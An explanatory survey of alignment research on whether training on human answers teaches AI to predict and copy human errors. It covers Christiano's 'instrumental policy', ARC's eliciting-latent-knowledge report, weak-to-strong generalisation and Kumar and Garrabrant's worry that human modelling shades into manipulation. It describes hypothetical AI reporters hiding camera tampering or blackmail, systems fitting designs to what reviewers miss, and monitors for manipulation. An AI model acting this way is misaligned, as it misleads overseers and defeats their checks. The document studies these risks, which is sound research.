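A network that predicts weak chess players' moves can still beat those players, depending on how it picks its own. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained networks on Lichess games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. They then varied the temperature, which determines how a network chooses among its predictions. At a temperature of 1, it picks each move with the probability it assigns to a person playing it. Near zero, it nearly always picks the most likely move.

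At very low temperature, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. The network capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement as a majority vote. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the other 60% divide evenly among six different blunders. A network that has learned these proportions plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, and always plays it at a temperature near zero. But if 45% of players make the same blunder, the network always makes that blunder at low temperature.

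They prove that, if every expert is equally likely to have supplied the answer to any question, a network that reproduces the average of its experts' probabilities can't outperform the best expert without some such change in how it chooses. They also find that moves varied less from player to player in the data capped at 1500, which could explain why voting helped less there. Most of the improvement in the other cases came from a small number of positions where a mistake would have badly hurt the player's chances.

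The networks still had to learn the blunders. In the example, blunders have 60% of the probability at the end of training because this minimises the log loss. Low temperature only keeps the network from playing them. If X always gave its most likely answer, people who saw those answers could think it had learned the subject but nothing about H's scattered errors, even though those errors had shaped its probabilities.

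In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to facts. They invented a network of people, places and relations, and generated text from simulated experts, each of whom knew part of the network and had wrong beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, a language model trained on their text answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

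Voting fails when experts share misconceptions, but a model can still do better than any single expert if the experts write mostly about what they know, since correct statements then outnumber wrong ones on each topic. It can also combine facts that no single expert has all of. In these set-ups, a model needs only the overall proportions of each answer and doesn't have to track who believes what, so it can outperform the people in the data with very little information about them as individuals. The simulated experts were much simpler than people. They had no opinions, and their errors did not come from common traits.

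### Learning who wrote the question

Language tasks have no engine to supply the right answer, but researchers can test whether it helps a model to be told who wrote each example. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) did this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, using three sets of examples written by paid workers. In one set, MNLI, a worker received a sentence and wrote a second that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither, and the model had to identify which. The other two sets contain multiple-choice questions. They trained BERT, a language model of the time, on each set twice, once with a code that identified the writer and once without.

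| Set of examples | Number of writers | Accuracy without the writer's code | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance, while the other two are statistically significant. Geva and colleagues concluded that "there is incentive for the model to capture this information". Their design is close to the test for usable information described earlier, except that they compared accuracy instead of loss.

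A model can often identify the writer of an example without being given the code. The researchers trained BERT to recognise the five most productive writers in each set. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for CommonsenseQA's writers and below 0.5 for MNLI's. In OpenBookQA, models were up to 23 percentage points less accurate on small groups of writers missing from the training data than on a random sample. Adding a few of a prolific writer's examples to the training data raised accuracy on that writer's other examples by 10 to 20 points in both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the questions themselves weren't unusually hard. This made little difference in MNLI, which is far larger.

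These workers wrote the questions, whereas the targets in iterated amplification are answers. BERT probably learned a link between a writer's phrasing and the correct option. But H also writes subquestions, and the wording of the engineer's question about the pump similarly reveals its answer. X could learn such habits whether or not it learned anything about H's opinions.

### Modelling the people who label

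Later research models people who answer questions that others have written. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on annotators, who label text, for example as toxic or as supporting some view. Older methods assume a hidden correct label and estimate how often each annotator departs from it. Newer methods predict each annotator's label, using either a separate output for each person or a learned vector that describes the person and feeds into a shared network. Methods often do best when they treat annotators as different but related, so that what a model learns about one helps it predict others.

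How much a model can learn about the people who answer depends heavily on the task. Xu and Jurgens cite studies in which people's moral values influenced their judgements of offensiveness more than where they came from, and others in which political and racial attitudes predicted judgements of toxicity. Demographic attributes didn't consistently explain disagreement about whether two words are similar or whether one sentence follows from another. This fits Shah's spectrum, since who answers has the clearest effect on the tasks that leave the most room for values.

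But some of the disagreement doesn't come from stable traits. In one study they report, annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. This limits how much knowing about the annotators can help a model predict their answers. Suppose someone answers yes-or-no questions and gives their usual answer to each question with the same probability q. Two of their answers to the same question then match with probability q² + (1 − q)². If this is 75%, q is about 0.85, and a model that knew the usual answer to every question would still have a loss of 0.42 nats, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. Knowledge of the subject and the person together could therefore reduce the loss by at most about 0.28 nats per question.

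*Beyond Demographics* (2025) fine-tuned large language models to predict how individuals would rate texts. Giving the models each person's gender, age, race and education didn't help significantly, but training on the person's own earlier ratings helped by a relatively large margin. The paper tested only those four attributes, because they were the ones its datasets had in common, so other group descriptions might do better. For iterated amplification, this suggests that most of the gain in predicting H would come from H's own earlier answers rather than from knowing what group H belongs to.

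### Predicting choices across psychology experiments

Chess skill and labelling habits each help on only one kind of task. Marcel Binz and colleagues aimed for something much broader in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They made a model called Centaur by fine-tuning Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on written records of 160 psychology experiments, including gambling, memory and learning tasks. The records contain more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people.

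Centaur's log loss averaged 0.44 nats per choice on people whose choices it hadn't trained on, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the fine-tuning and 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. The researchers then tested Centaur on three tasks that differed from its training data. One replaced the spaceships in a training task with magic carpets, another added a third option to a task that had two in training, and the last tested logical reasoning, which the training data had not covered. Centaur predicted people better than unmodified Llama on all three.

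The 0.14-nat difference between Llama and Centaur includes more than the gain from learning about people. Fine-tuning also taught Centaur how the records are laid out and how the tasks work, both of which count as background here. The transfer results are better evidence of general knowledge about people, since a rule about spaceships wouldn't help with logic. But some of the gain in those results might also come from greater familiarity with records of experiments.

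Critics have questioned how well Centaur understands the tasks. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some of the records with an order to always choose a particular option. Centaur often went on predicting what the original participants had chosen, although someone following the new instructions would have chosen that option every time. It may have relied on patterns in the sequence of choices and made little use of the question. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur's memory for digits in *Centaur: A model without a theory*. People can usually repeat about seven digits, whereas Centaur could repeat 256.

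Both criticisms concern whether Centaur works like a human mind. A model can reduce its loss without working like one, as long as it predicts the answers to its training questions correctly. But the failures do matter for how well Centaur generalizes. A shared model of human memory should have predicted that people forget long lists in any format. Centaur seems to have learned regularities that hold across many experiments but fail when the set-up changes in a way that the training data didn't cover.

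### What language models expect of people

General language models also learn assumptions about people before any such fine-tuning. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really Are* (ICLR 2025), Ryan Liu and colleagues asked models including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Claude 3 Opus to predict people's choices between gambles, or to choose as a person would. The models' answers were closer to expected value theory than people's real choices were. That theory favors a 50% chance of $100, worth $50 on average, over a certain $45, though many people would take the $45.

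In a second comparison, the models read about someone's choices and inferred what that person wanted. Their inferences were highly correlated with those that human participants made from the same choices. Like the models, people tend to assume that others are rational when interpreting their behavior. The models had thus learned something about how people see each other, rather than how people decide. The models all date from 2024, and later ones may predict choices better.

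If a model predicts people's choices inaccurately, training can lower its loss by correcting those predictions. Suppose 70% of people take the $45, but a model expects only 30% to do so. Correcting the expectation would lower its average loss on questions of this kind by 0.34 nats, from 0.95 to 0.61. If developers built X from a language model with such a bias, training on H's answers would push it towards a more accurate view of human choice, as long as H's questions involved enough choices of this sort. Binz and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since fine-tuning on real choices reduced the loss on every kind of task they tried.

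### Traits that pass through neutral data

In the experiments described so far, some human trait is detectable in the answers, at least statistically. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that language models can also pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out everything except plain numbers, they fine-tuned a student model on the sequences. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

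This worked when teacher and student came from the same starting model, and generally failed when they came from different ones. The researchers also proved a result that helps explain why. If two networks start with the same parameters and one is changed slightly, a small step of training the other on the changed network's outputs moves its parameters in the same general direction, whatever the inputs are. The teacher's liking for owls and the slight shift in its numbers both come from the same change in its parameters, so a student trained to copy the numbers tends to acquire the liking for owls too.

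H is a person and shares no starting parameters with X, so H's fondness for owls couldn't reach X in this way through answers about permutations. It could still do so through ordinary side channels. However, a developer might well build the human predictor H' and X from the same language model. Fine-tuning H' on transcripts would change its parameters to reflect H's opinions as well as H's way of splitting questions, and some of those opinions could then pass to X through targets about arithmetic. Starting H' and X from different language models should prevent most of this.

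The loss measure would miss such a transfer. Liking owls helps a student predict numbers only through the tiny shift in the numbers, so it barely reduces the loss. The student acquires the preference as a side effect of fitting that shift. If H' and X have a common origin, a low measured incentive on a technical task therefore doesn't establish that X has learned nothing about H.

### From narrow to general prediction

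The studies differ in what their models learned about people and in how many kinds of question that knowledge helped with. The placements below are based only on the tests the researchers ran, since knowledge that helped on one task might also have helped on untested ones.

| Evidence | What the model learned about people | Where it helped | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, Maia-2 and Maia-3 | Which moves players of each strength make | All stages of a chess game | Narrow |
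| Networks fine-tuned on single players | One player's departures from the average | That player's chess | Very narrow |
| Skill probes on chess language models | How strong the players are | All stages of a chess game | Narrow, but a single trait explains many moves |
| Networks that outplay their sources | How often people choose each move or state each fact | Chess, and simulated experts' text | Narrow, with no individual model required |
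| BERT with the writer's code | How particular people phrase questions | One set of examples at a time | Very narrow |
| Models of annotators | How individuals judge texts | Mostly related judgements, such as toxicity | Narrow to intermediate |
| Centaur | Regularities in people's choices | Many psychology experiments, including some new kinds | Closest to general |
| Language models' expectations of rationality | A broad but inaccurate view of how people choose | Gambles, and inferences about what people want | General in form, with systematic errors |

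Subliminal learning has no place in the table because the students learned a model's trait, and only one that shared their origin.

Player skill is the clearest example of a shared trait, because the same estimate improves predictions in the opening, in an attack and in an endgame, but chess shows this only within one subject. A chess player's tendency to overlook threats might reflect a more general carelessness that also appears in sums and legal judgements, but learning this connection would not help a network predict chess moves. Centaur's training data covered many kinds of task, so it had more chances to learn such traits, but the data mostly came from different people in different experiments. Centaur could therefore learn what people have in common across tasks more easily than how one person's habits carry over from one task to another. A model would have to learn how those habits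 carry over to predict a particular H on a wide range of questions.

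## Answering the question versus predicting what the human would say

If X starts as a language model pretrained on human text, it can already predict people to some extent. The main question is then whether training on H's answers rewards X for using that ability. Predicting H's habits lowers the loss as much as it would without pretraining, but X no longer needs much data or capacity to learn how.

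Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) compare pretraining to predicting what a camera will show in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. For a language model, the camera is the whole process that leads from events in the world to what people write, and then to the text developers collect. They think a capable model has to represent the world as well as a text's author, because what people write depends so much on their surroundings. They are less sure that this view still fits a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

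If the picture is right, X could answer a question either by reporting what it has worked out about the world or by predicting what a person would write.

### Two policies that agree when people are right

Christiano set out the problem in a 2021 post, *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. He imagines a model that sees a few days of video and answers questions such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People supply the training answers. Under the intended policy, the model works out what Alice will do and puts the result into words, while under the instrumental policy it works out the same thing and then predicts what the human labelers would say. A companion post, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, explains that the second policy is called instrumental because it answers well only as a means of getting a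 low loss.

The two policies give the same answers wherever people are right. If someone blackmails Alice and hides it well, the intended policy would reveal the blackmail when asked, but the instrumental policy would leave it out, because the labellers wouldn't have noticed it.

A commenter objected that people set up the training, so any "real" answer is ultimately a human answer. Christiano granted that nobody has a precise general definition of answering honestly. But people can be mistaken or manipulated, so imitating them is clearly different from answering honestly. If an intruder enters a data centre and edits the surveillance logs, the answer "No one entered the data centre" is wrong even if every human observer would give it.

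For some questions, the two policies are the same. Another commenter gave the example "Is this good art?", where the right answer depends on who is answering. In the transit comparison, X is likewise supposed to predict how H weighs disruption against cost, but not to copy H's mistakes about what the disruption will be.

### A thousand labelled questions

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether a room contains a chair. People answer 980 of them correctly. In the other 20 rooms, a table partly hides the chair, and people wrongly answer no. The model can identify what is in every room, and it can also predict which chairs people will overlook.

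| Policy | Answers that match the labels | True answers | Lowest total log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended, allowing a 2% chance that any label is wrong | 980 | 1,000 | 98 nats |
| Instrumental | 1,000 | 980 | 0 nats |

The intended policy's loss is −980 ln 0.98 − 20 ln 0.02, or about 98 nats. The instrumental policy avoids all of this loss because it can predict the errors. If people made 20 errors at random, both policies would have a loss of 98 nats. If there were 40 half-hidden chairs and people missed an unpredictable half of them, the instrumental policy's loss would be 40 ln 2, or about 28 nats, and its advantage would fall to about 70 nats.

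A model can get this advantage without predicting people on every question. It could answer honestly in general and store one exception, that half-hidden chairs count as absent. Such a model would be wrong about some chairs but might still report the blackmail. But as with the hurry trait, a general model of people could be shorter than a long list of exceptions, so varied errors favour the full instrumental policy more than a single recurring error does.

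The number of questions also matters. Suppose the intended policy were 500 bits shorter to describe. With 1,000 questions, predicting the errors saves 98 nats, or about 141 bits, so the intended policy would still have the shorter total description. With 4,000 questions and the same error rate, the saving would be 566 bits, and the instrumental policy would have the shorter total description. Christiano's general point is that even a small advantage dominates in a large enough dataset. If people made a predictable error on only one question in 10,000, the instrumental policy would need about 340,000 questions to make up the 500 bits.

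Predicting H's wording can give X a larger advantage than predicting H's mistakes. A commenter on the companion post noted that many strings of text correctly answer the same question, and a model that imitates people has to choose the one they would use. If each answer had eight equally good wordings and H always picked a predictable one, knowing H's preference would reduce X's loss by ln 8, or 2.08 nats, per question. Over 1,000 questions, that is 21 times the reduction from the overlooked chairs. X could still answer honestly in H's style, so this advantage doesn't by itself favour false answers. But it rewards X for consulting its model of H on every question, including those where H is right.

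### The cost of translation

Even with perfect labels, training might favour the instrumental policy because it is simpler. Answering honestly requires translating the model's internal picture of the world into human language, with rules for what counts as a chair or as blackmail. The instrumental policy can skip most of those rules. If the model already predicts what people will say, this policy only has to pick out the prediction of what someone will enter into the training set.

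Christiano illustrates this with invented numbers. The world-model takes a trillion bits to describe. The honest translation adds 10,000 bits, while the pointer to human answers adds 1,000, so the instrumental policy is 9,000 bits shorter. The errors in about 64,000 of the chair questions would give it an equally large advantage.

The translation may be easier for a pretrained language model than these numbers suggest, because it has already learned a lot about what words refer to. But it learned this by predicting text that people wrote, so it is hard to say whether this knowledge makes it easier to give honest answers or only human-sounding ones.

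In a later post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano argued that the instrumental policy might be simpler even without an existing human model to reuse. Suppose a person thinks in terms of whole objects, while the AI represents the world as small parts that move. Let s be a history of events as the person would describe it, P(s) how likely the person thinks that history is, and O(s) what a camera would record. Let s′, P′ and O′ be the AI's versions. If ω is the recording, the two policies answer a question q as follows:

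Human answer = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Intended answer = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The first formula infers what a person would believe after seeing the recording. The second takes the AI's own beliefs and converts them into human terms with a map c. The first requires P and O, while the second requires c, which might be more complicated. The first fails whenever the recording is misleading, for instance because machines too small to see have hacked the camera. Christiano called this argument "kind of shaky".

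### Cleaner labels

The simplest remedy is to stop penalising honest answers. Christiano proposed that a model should produce pairs of answers, and that training should penalise an answer only when people are confident that it is worse than the other. Training would then not penalise differences in wording. Of the 20 errors about chairs, only those that people insisted on would still favour the instrumental policy.

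Mistakes that the model can't detect do no harm in this respect. If the model doesn't know that there is a chair behind the table, neither policy can use that fact. The danger arises when the model knows about the chair and knows that people will miss it. Developers could use that knowledge by training the model to point out how people might be wrong. The model might learn to invent plausible excuses instead, though Christiano thought training wouldn't actively favour this.

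A more careful labelling process could catch many of the remaining errors. Where the hasty process asks one person what happened, the careful one might combine more camera footage, answers from many people and help from AI systems. Developers would then include questions in the training data on which the careful process had corrected the hasty one, so that predicting hasty labellers no longer gave the lowest loss. But a model could learn to predict the careful labellers instead. The same problem arises with any process developers use, because they can't supply examples of mistakes that their best process misses.

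Christiano responded by shortening the description of the intended policy. The network has two output heads on one shared world-model. Training first fixes the heads and part of the world-model, leaving out how people answer questions. It then fills in the rest, requiring the heads to agree on a set of reliable labels. If only one in 2^10,000 possible models of people uses language correctly, requiring the human model to agree with an honest head narrows the choice as much as 10,000 bits of description would. Describing the honest head takes 10,000 bits but saves 10,000 in describing the human model, so it adds nothing to the total length.

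The careful labels are meant to break the tie. In Christiano's illustration, predicting hasty labels takes 1,000 bits and predicting careful labels takes 2,000. The first head has to match the careful labels, and the saving in bits comes from agreement on questions that even the hasty process gets right.

| First head | Second head | Bits to describe both | Bits saved by agreement | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
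| Answers honestly | Predicts hasty labels | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Predicts careful labels | Predicts careful labels | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Predicts careful labels | Predicts hasty labels | At least 2,000 | At most 1,000, by assumption | At least 1,000 |

Training favors the honest head if the last combination saves less than its assumed maximum. The method also needs a stop-gradient on the honest head. Otherwise, training could make the heads agree by simplifying the world-model until every question had a simple answer. Christiano called his assumptions "somewhat-heroic" and doubted that the details would hold up. A researcher who worked on the idea with him described numerous problems and some patches in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. The mismatch argument adds another problem, because even under this scheme, a model that infers what people would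 believe from the recording may be simpler than one with an honest head.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The problem became the subject of *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a long report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano then worked. The report describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One network predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and the system picks a plan whose predicted result looks good. Some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The network would have worked this out to predict the picture correctly, so the developers add a "reporter", a second output that answers questions about what the network knows.

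"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls a reporter that follows the intended policy a direct translator, and one that follows the instrumental policy a human simulator. Most of the report assumes that the labels contain no errors, so both reporters have the same training loss. It proposes ways to favour the direct translator and looks for a counterexample to each. A counterexample only has to be possible, because the goal is a method that works however the network reasons.

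One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people and write the labels. The operator knows about tricks that an observer would miss, so a reporter that predicts what an ordinary observer would say would get some labels wrong. But a reporter could instead predict what an observer would say after checking for every trick a person might think of. That reporter would match all the operator's labels and still miss tampering that relies on physics nobody understands.

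*Imitative generalisation* tries to give people the knowledge that a network would otherwise learn from data. Suppose every husky in a set of labelled photographs stands on snow, and developers want to identify huskies on grass. A network might learn that a white foreground means "husky". Imitative generalisation instead searches for notes z that people find plausible and that help them predict the known labels. In symbols, it maximises

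ln P_H(z) + Σ ln P_H(y | x, z),

where P_H(z) is how plausible people find the notes, and P_H(y | x, z) is the probability that people who have the notes give to the label y for photograph x. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" scores better than "a husky is a photograph with a white foreground", because people find it more plausible and it fits the data equally well. People then label the new photographs with the help of these notes, and another network learns from their labels. The notes carry over what the data contain, and people decide how to generalise from them.

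Text is a poor way to record everything a network can learn, so the notes might have to include a neural network with labels on its parts. People would then have to notice if a part labelled "husky detector" really detected snow. In the ARC report's counterexample, the notes that give the best predictions might describe the world without any concept for a diamond or a robber. People could use such notes to predict the video perfectly and still not know whether the diamond was in the vault.

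The report also considers training penalties based on how a reporter works:

| What training penalises | Why this might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Long descriptions | A human simulator has to contain a whole human model | If the prediction network is large enough, translating from it may take even longer to describe |
| Computation | A translator can reuse the network's reasoning, while a simulator has to work through a person's | Human reasoning may be cheap to reproduce on the training questions |
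| Using late stages of the network's calculation | The network can work out that a thief took the diamond before it works out what the camera shows | It may learn even earlier that the camera will fool people |
| Working with many different prediction networks | A simulator needs only the predicted video, so it works with more of them | A simulator could recognise its own network and give nonsense with any other |
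| Inconsistency between similar situations | A simulator reports tampering only where people could see it | A reporter might find a consistent false story |

These counterexamples don't show that the penalties would fail in practice. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later idea, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more. For example, the diamond might be safe in one situation and replaced by a convincing fake in another. A human simulator would give the same answer in both situations, while a direct translator would give different answers. Rewarding variation alone could also favour answers that vary for no good reason, so the method would need a further check on what the variation means.

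### Hiding information about people

If the instrumental policy relies on a model of people, developers could try to build an AI without one. Christiano considered this in 2021 and agreed that it would defeat the argument about reuse. An AI with no information about humans has no human predictor to reuse, so the instrumental policy loses its 9,000-bit advantage.

But Christiano thought some information would almost inevitably leak in. Anything people make shows something about how they think. A photograph of a kitchen shows what people group together and what they expect to reach easily. The model could use such clues to help predict how people answer questions, while the intended policy might not benefit from them. Training could then produce something between the two policies. He thought moderate leakage might be fine, but it would leave him quite uncomfortable. A language model's whole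 training set contains such clues, since removing every psychology textbook would still leave text in which people explain, argue and make mistakes.

In the mismatch argument, a model needs information about how people picture the world, and the labels are another source of it. Correct answers are enough to show which concepts people use, and errors add more information. In the chair example, the pattern of mistakes carries 141 bits per 1,000 questions beyond the truth about the rooms, so ten million labels with the same error rate would carry about 1.4 million bits. Developers can't hide this information without giving up the labels. The ARC report likewise treats reuse of the prediction network's human model as a side issue, because a reporter might build its own even if the prediction network had none.

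Christiano's broader worry was that hiding information from an AI is "security through obscurity", a computer security term for protection that depends on attackers not knowing how a system works. An AI that gets better at drawing inferences might eventually work out any fixed set of facts its developers hide. He distinguished this from making the training process too complex for the model to predict, for example by involving other AI systems. That would be more like relying on a secret key, or on the defender having more computing power, and the complexity could grow along with the model. He preferred methods that would work even if the AI had a good model of people, but said he might return to hiding information if everything else failed.

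Developers would also need a way to check that the hiding had worked. One method is an adversary test:

1. The model processes a question and produces internal activity.
2. A second network, the adversary, reads this activity and tries to extract some fact that the model isn't supposed to know.
3. Training changes the model until the adversary can't succeed.

This works for a fact that varies, such as a secret number that the developers pick at random each time. If the adversary can guess the number more often than chance, the activity must have revealed it. But human nature doesn't vary between training runs, and nobody can repeat the training in worlds with different kinds of people to compare the results.

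The developers could instead train the adversary to answer questions about people, such as whether they would notice the half-hidden chair. But an adversary that is itself a pretrained language model could answer correctly without reading the model's activity. Comparing its performance with and without the activity wouldn't solve this, because the difference could be zero even if the activity contained a complete model of people. An adversary with little training or computing power would know less beforehand, but the model might then encode what it knows about people in a form the adversary couldn't read. Garrabrant's comparison with credit scoring has the same problem. Race varies between applicants, so a test can measure it, but most of what makes people human doesn't vary between people.

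### Do models copy their supervisors' errors?

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tested a version of the problem with a small model in place of the human. The small model labelled the training data for a larger one. The larger model often became more accurate than its supervisor, so it hadn't copied every label, though it had copied some of the errors.

The evidence for copying comes from how often the two models agreed. Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time. A student that is always right would agree with it on exactly 70% of questions. If they agree on 80%, both must be wrong on at least 10% of questions, which is a third of the supervisor's errors. In the experiments, agreement was consistently high and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. The student might have made some of the shared errors anyway.

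The student agreed with its supervisor less when it was much larger than the supervisor. Agreement also fell when the researchers rewarded the student for making confident predictions even where these contradicted the supervisor, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. These results are mildly encouraging, since the instrumental policy would have copied every error it could predict. But the student had no special knowledge of the mistakes small models make, whereas a model pretrained on human text has seen a huge number of human mistakes and might find H's errors much easier to predict.

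*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a supervisor with 70% accuracy and reach 75%. It attributes the improvement to complementary knowledge. For 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, the paper measures how similar the student's and supervisor's answers are before training. If the two models know different things, training can combine their knowledge, but a student that shares its supervisor's misconceptions lacks the knowledge to correct them. X might share many of H's misconceptions if it learned about the world from human text.

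*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a theoretical study of linear models, argues that developers should choose a weak supervisor by which of its errors the student inherits, not by its accuracy alone. In the chair example, a labeller who makes 50 random slips is less accurate than one who overlooks the same kind of chair 20 times, but a student can inherit the second labeller's habit much more easily.

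Other experiments test whether a model that gives a wrong answer still contains the right one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained linear probes on the models' internal activity to tell true answers from false ones. They used only prompts without Bob to train the probes, according to *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), which repeated the experiments.

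The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful prompts. AUROC measures how reliably a score ranks true answers above false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if AUROC were 0.95 without Bob and 0.55 with him, the probe would raise the 0.55 to about 0.91. On questions harder than those it was trained on, the probe recovered 75% of the gap. The correct answers were easiest to find in the middle layers, which fits the chess results, where Maia-2 still represented threats that it predicted a novice would ignore.

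Developers can therefore sometimes recover the right answers from a network that gives wrong ones. But Mallen and colleagues could train their probes on prompts where the models' answers were known to be true. Human-labeled data contains no word that marks the questions people get wrong. Training a probe on questions people can answer leaves the same ambiguity as training the reporter, because "true" and "what a person would say" describe the answers to those questions equally well.

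### Whether amplification helps

Iterated amplification could reduce the instrumental policy's advantage by improving H's answers. If H, with help from copies of X, caught 15 of the 20 errors about chairs, the saving from predicting H's errors would fall from 98 nats to about 31. The two policies would also give different answers less often.

How many errors H catches depends on which policy the copies of X follow. If H asks an honest X whether the room contains a chair, X's answer will include the one behind the table. If X follows the instrumental policy, it gives the answer a person would give, which misses the chair. H would then have to find the chair by asking smaller questions, such as whether anything that looks like a leg is visible under the table. Christiano saw some hope in the order of training, because developers only need to have avoided corrupted labels before a given time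 to have a model that works at that time. An honest early version of X could therefore help protect the labels for the next version.

Amplification might also make the instrumental policy harder to carry out. In the comments on his 2021 post, Christiano said amplification was probably the most important difference between the hasty and the careful labelling processes, because it was the only scalable way to make the careful one much more complex. A network can't easily simulate another network as large as itself, let alone several copies that respond to one another, so X would need a shortcut to predict the amplified answers. It might answer the question honestly, or it might estimate what answer the group of copies would settle on, which could include their shared mistakes.

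The ARC report considers the best case for amplification, in which AI assistants honestly help people understand the world, and still finds a counterexample. Gradient descent may discover things that would take far more resources to discover in a form people can understand. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. With limited resources, the amplified human would then know less than the network being trained. A reporter that predicted the amplified human's answers would match every label but would still say the diamond was safe if the theft relied on something the amplified human didn't understand.

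## Whether AI systems should be kept from modelling people

A model that predicts people's answers may repeat their mistakes. Kumar and Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* that knowledge of people also makes an AI system harder to check and more dangerous if something goes wrong. They wanted researchers to put more work into safe systems that do without such knowledge, though they didn't claim their arguments settled the matter.

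They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to evaluate it, such as approving a plan that looks good after a few minutes' thought. They use "human model" to mean a model of these procedures, such as a network that predicts whether H would say yes or no to a description of an outcome.

### Human judgement as a test

Suppose developers build an AI system to design transit networks. They run it on invented cities, including some very odd ones, and people inspect the designs, which look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that how much this should reassure the developers depends on whether the system models people. If it doesn't, a design that looks good is probably good, because the system had no way to aim directly at looking good. If it does, it may have fitted its designs to the reviewers' judgement. They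 compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying old papers, where a higher score is weaker evidence of how well the student knows the subject.

Shah put the point in machine-learning terms in his 2019 Alignment Newsletter summary of the post. Human approval can serve as a "test set", data that developers keep out of training to check the result, but not if the system has already optimised for approval. In iterated amplification, X trains on H's answers, so a later check by H, or by people who think like H, isn't independent.

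The table below gives an invented example. In every row, reviewers approve 90% of the good designs.

| System | Share of designs that are good | Share of bad designs that reviewers approve | Chance that an approved design is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't model people | 20% | 10% | 69% |
| Models people, but designs no better | 20% | 60% | 27% |
| Models people and designs better | 60% | 60% | 69% |

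Knowledge of people can also help a system design better networks, for instance by showing it where passengers get lost. With these numbers, this knowledge would have to triple the share of good designs for approval to be as informative as it was without a human model.

Even a system that knows nothing about people has part of this problem. In the first row, bad designs that look good make up 8% of all designs but 31% of the approved ones. Developers who keep rejecting designs and adjusting the system until something passes are therefore selecting partly for bad designs that look good. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the pressure from training, because it acts only when developers do an audit, whereas training can push a system towards approval at every step.

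In a comment on the post, Shah agreed that less independent audits increase the risk but thought this mattered far less than getting the training method right. He also pointed out that a system that reliably passes the audit must have some information about human preferences, and so has something like a human model anyway. As a partial answer, the table suggests that knowledge about people spoils the test only when it is knowledge of what reviewers overlook, which raises the share of bad designs that pass. Knowing what passengers need raises the share of good designs. Training on approval rewards both kinds of knowledge.

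### From modelling to manipulation

The 2019 post's other main argument concerns bugs. Developers may build something slightly different from what they intended, so they want every system similar to the intended one to be safe too. A good psychological model would make it much easier for a faulty system to deceive people, hide its behaviour or find gaps in their security. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore describe human modelling as "very close to human manipulation in design space". They also worry that a sign error could make a system pursue the opposite of what people value, that outsiders could extort a system by threatening those values, that detailed simulations of people might suffer, and that a model of people might contain goal-directed parts.

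By 2021, Garrabrant thought the post had left out his strongest reason. He said that drawing a line between good and bad behaviour is very hard, but developers only need a boundary that excludes all the bad behaviour and allows enough useful behaviour to get the world through the dangerous period. "Think about better transistors, and don't even start thinking about people" might be such a boundary. He guessed that after 20 years of serious effort, researchers might be able to tell whether a highly capable system was thinking about physics or about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether a system that thinks about people was trying to manipulate H or helping H legitimately.

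A commenter suggested that tricking the judge should be easier to notice in physics than in tasks that involve dealing with people. Tricking the judge is nothing like solving a physics problem, but good ways of dealing with people shade gradually into bad ones, as honest explanation does into slanted persuasion.

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm in 95% of the runs in which a system thinks about people, and one run in 1,000 involves manipulation. If honest physics work sets off the alarm 1% of the time, 1,000 runs produce about 11 alarms, one of which is probably real, and reviewers could check them all. In a sales task, honest work also requires thinking about people, so the same monitor would raise about 950 alarms for one real case. The monitor would be useless for sales tasks without another way to recognise manipulation.

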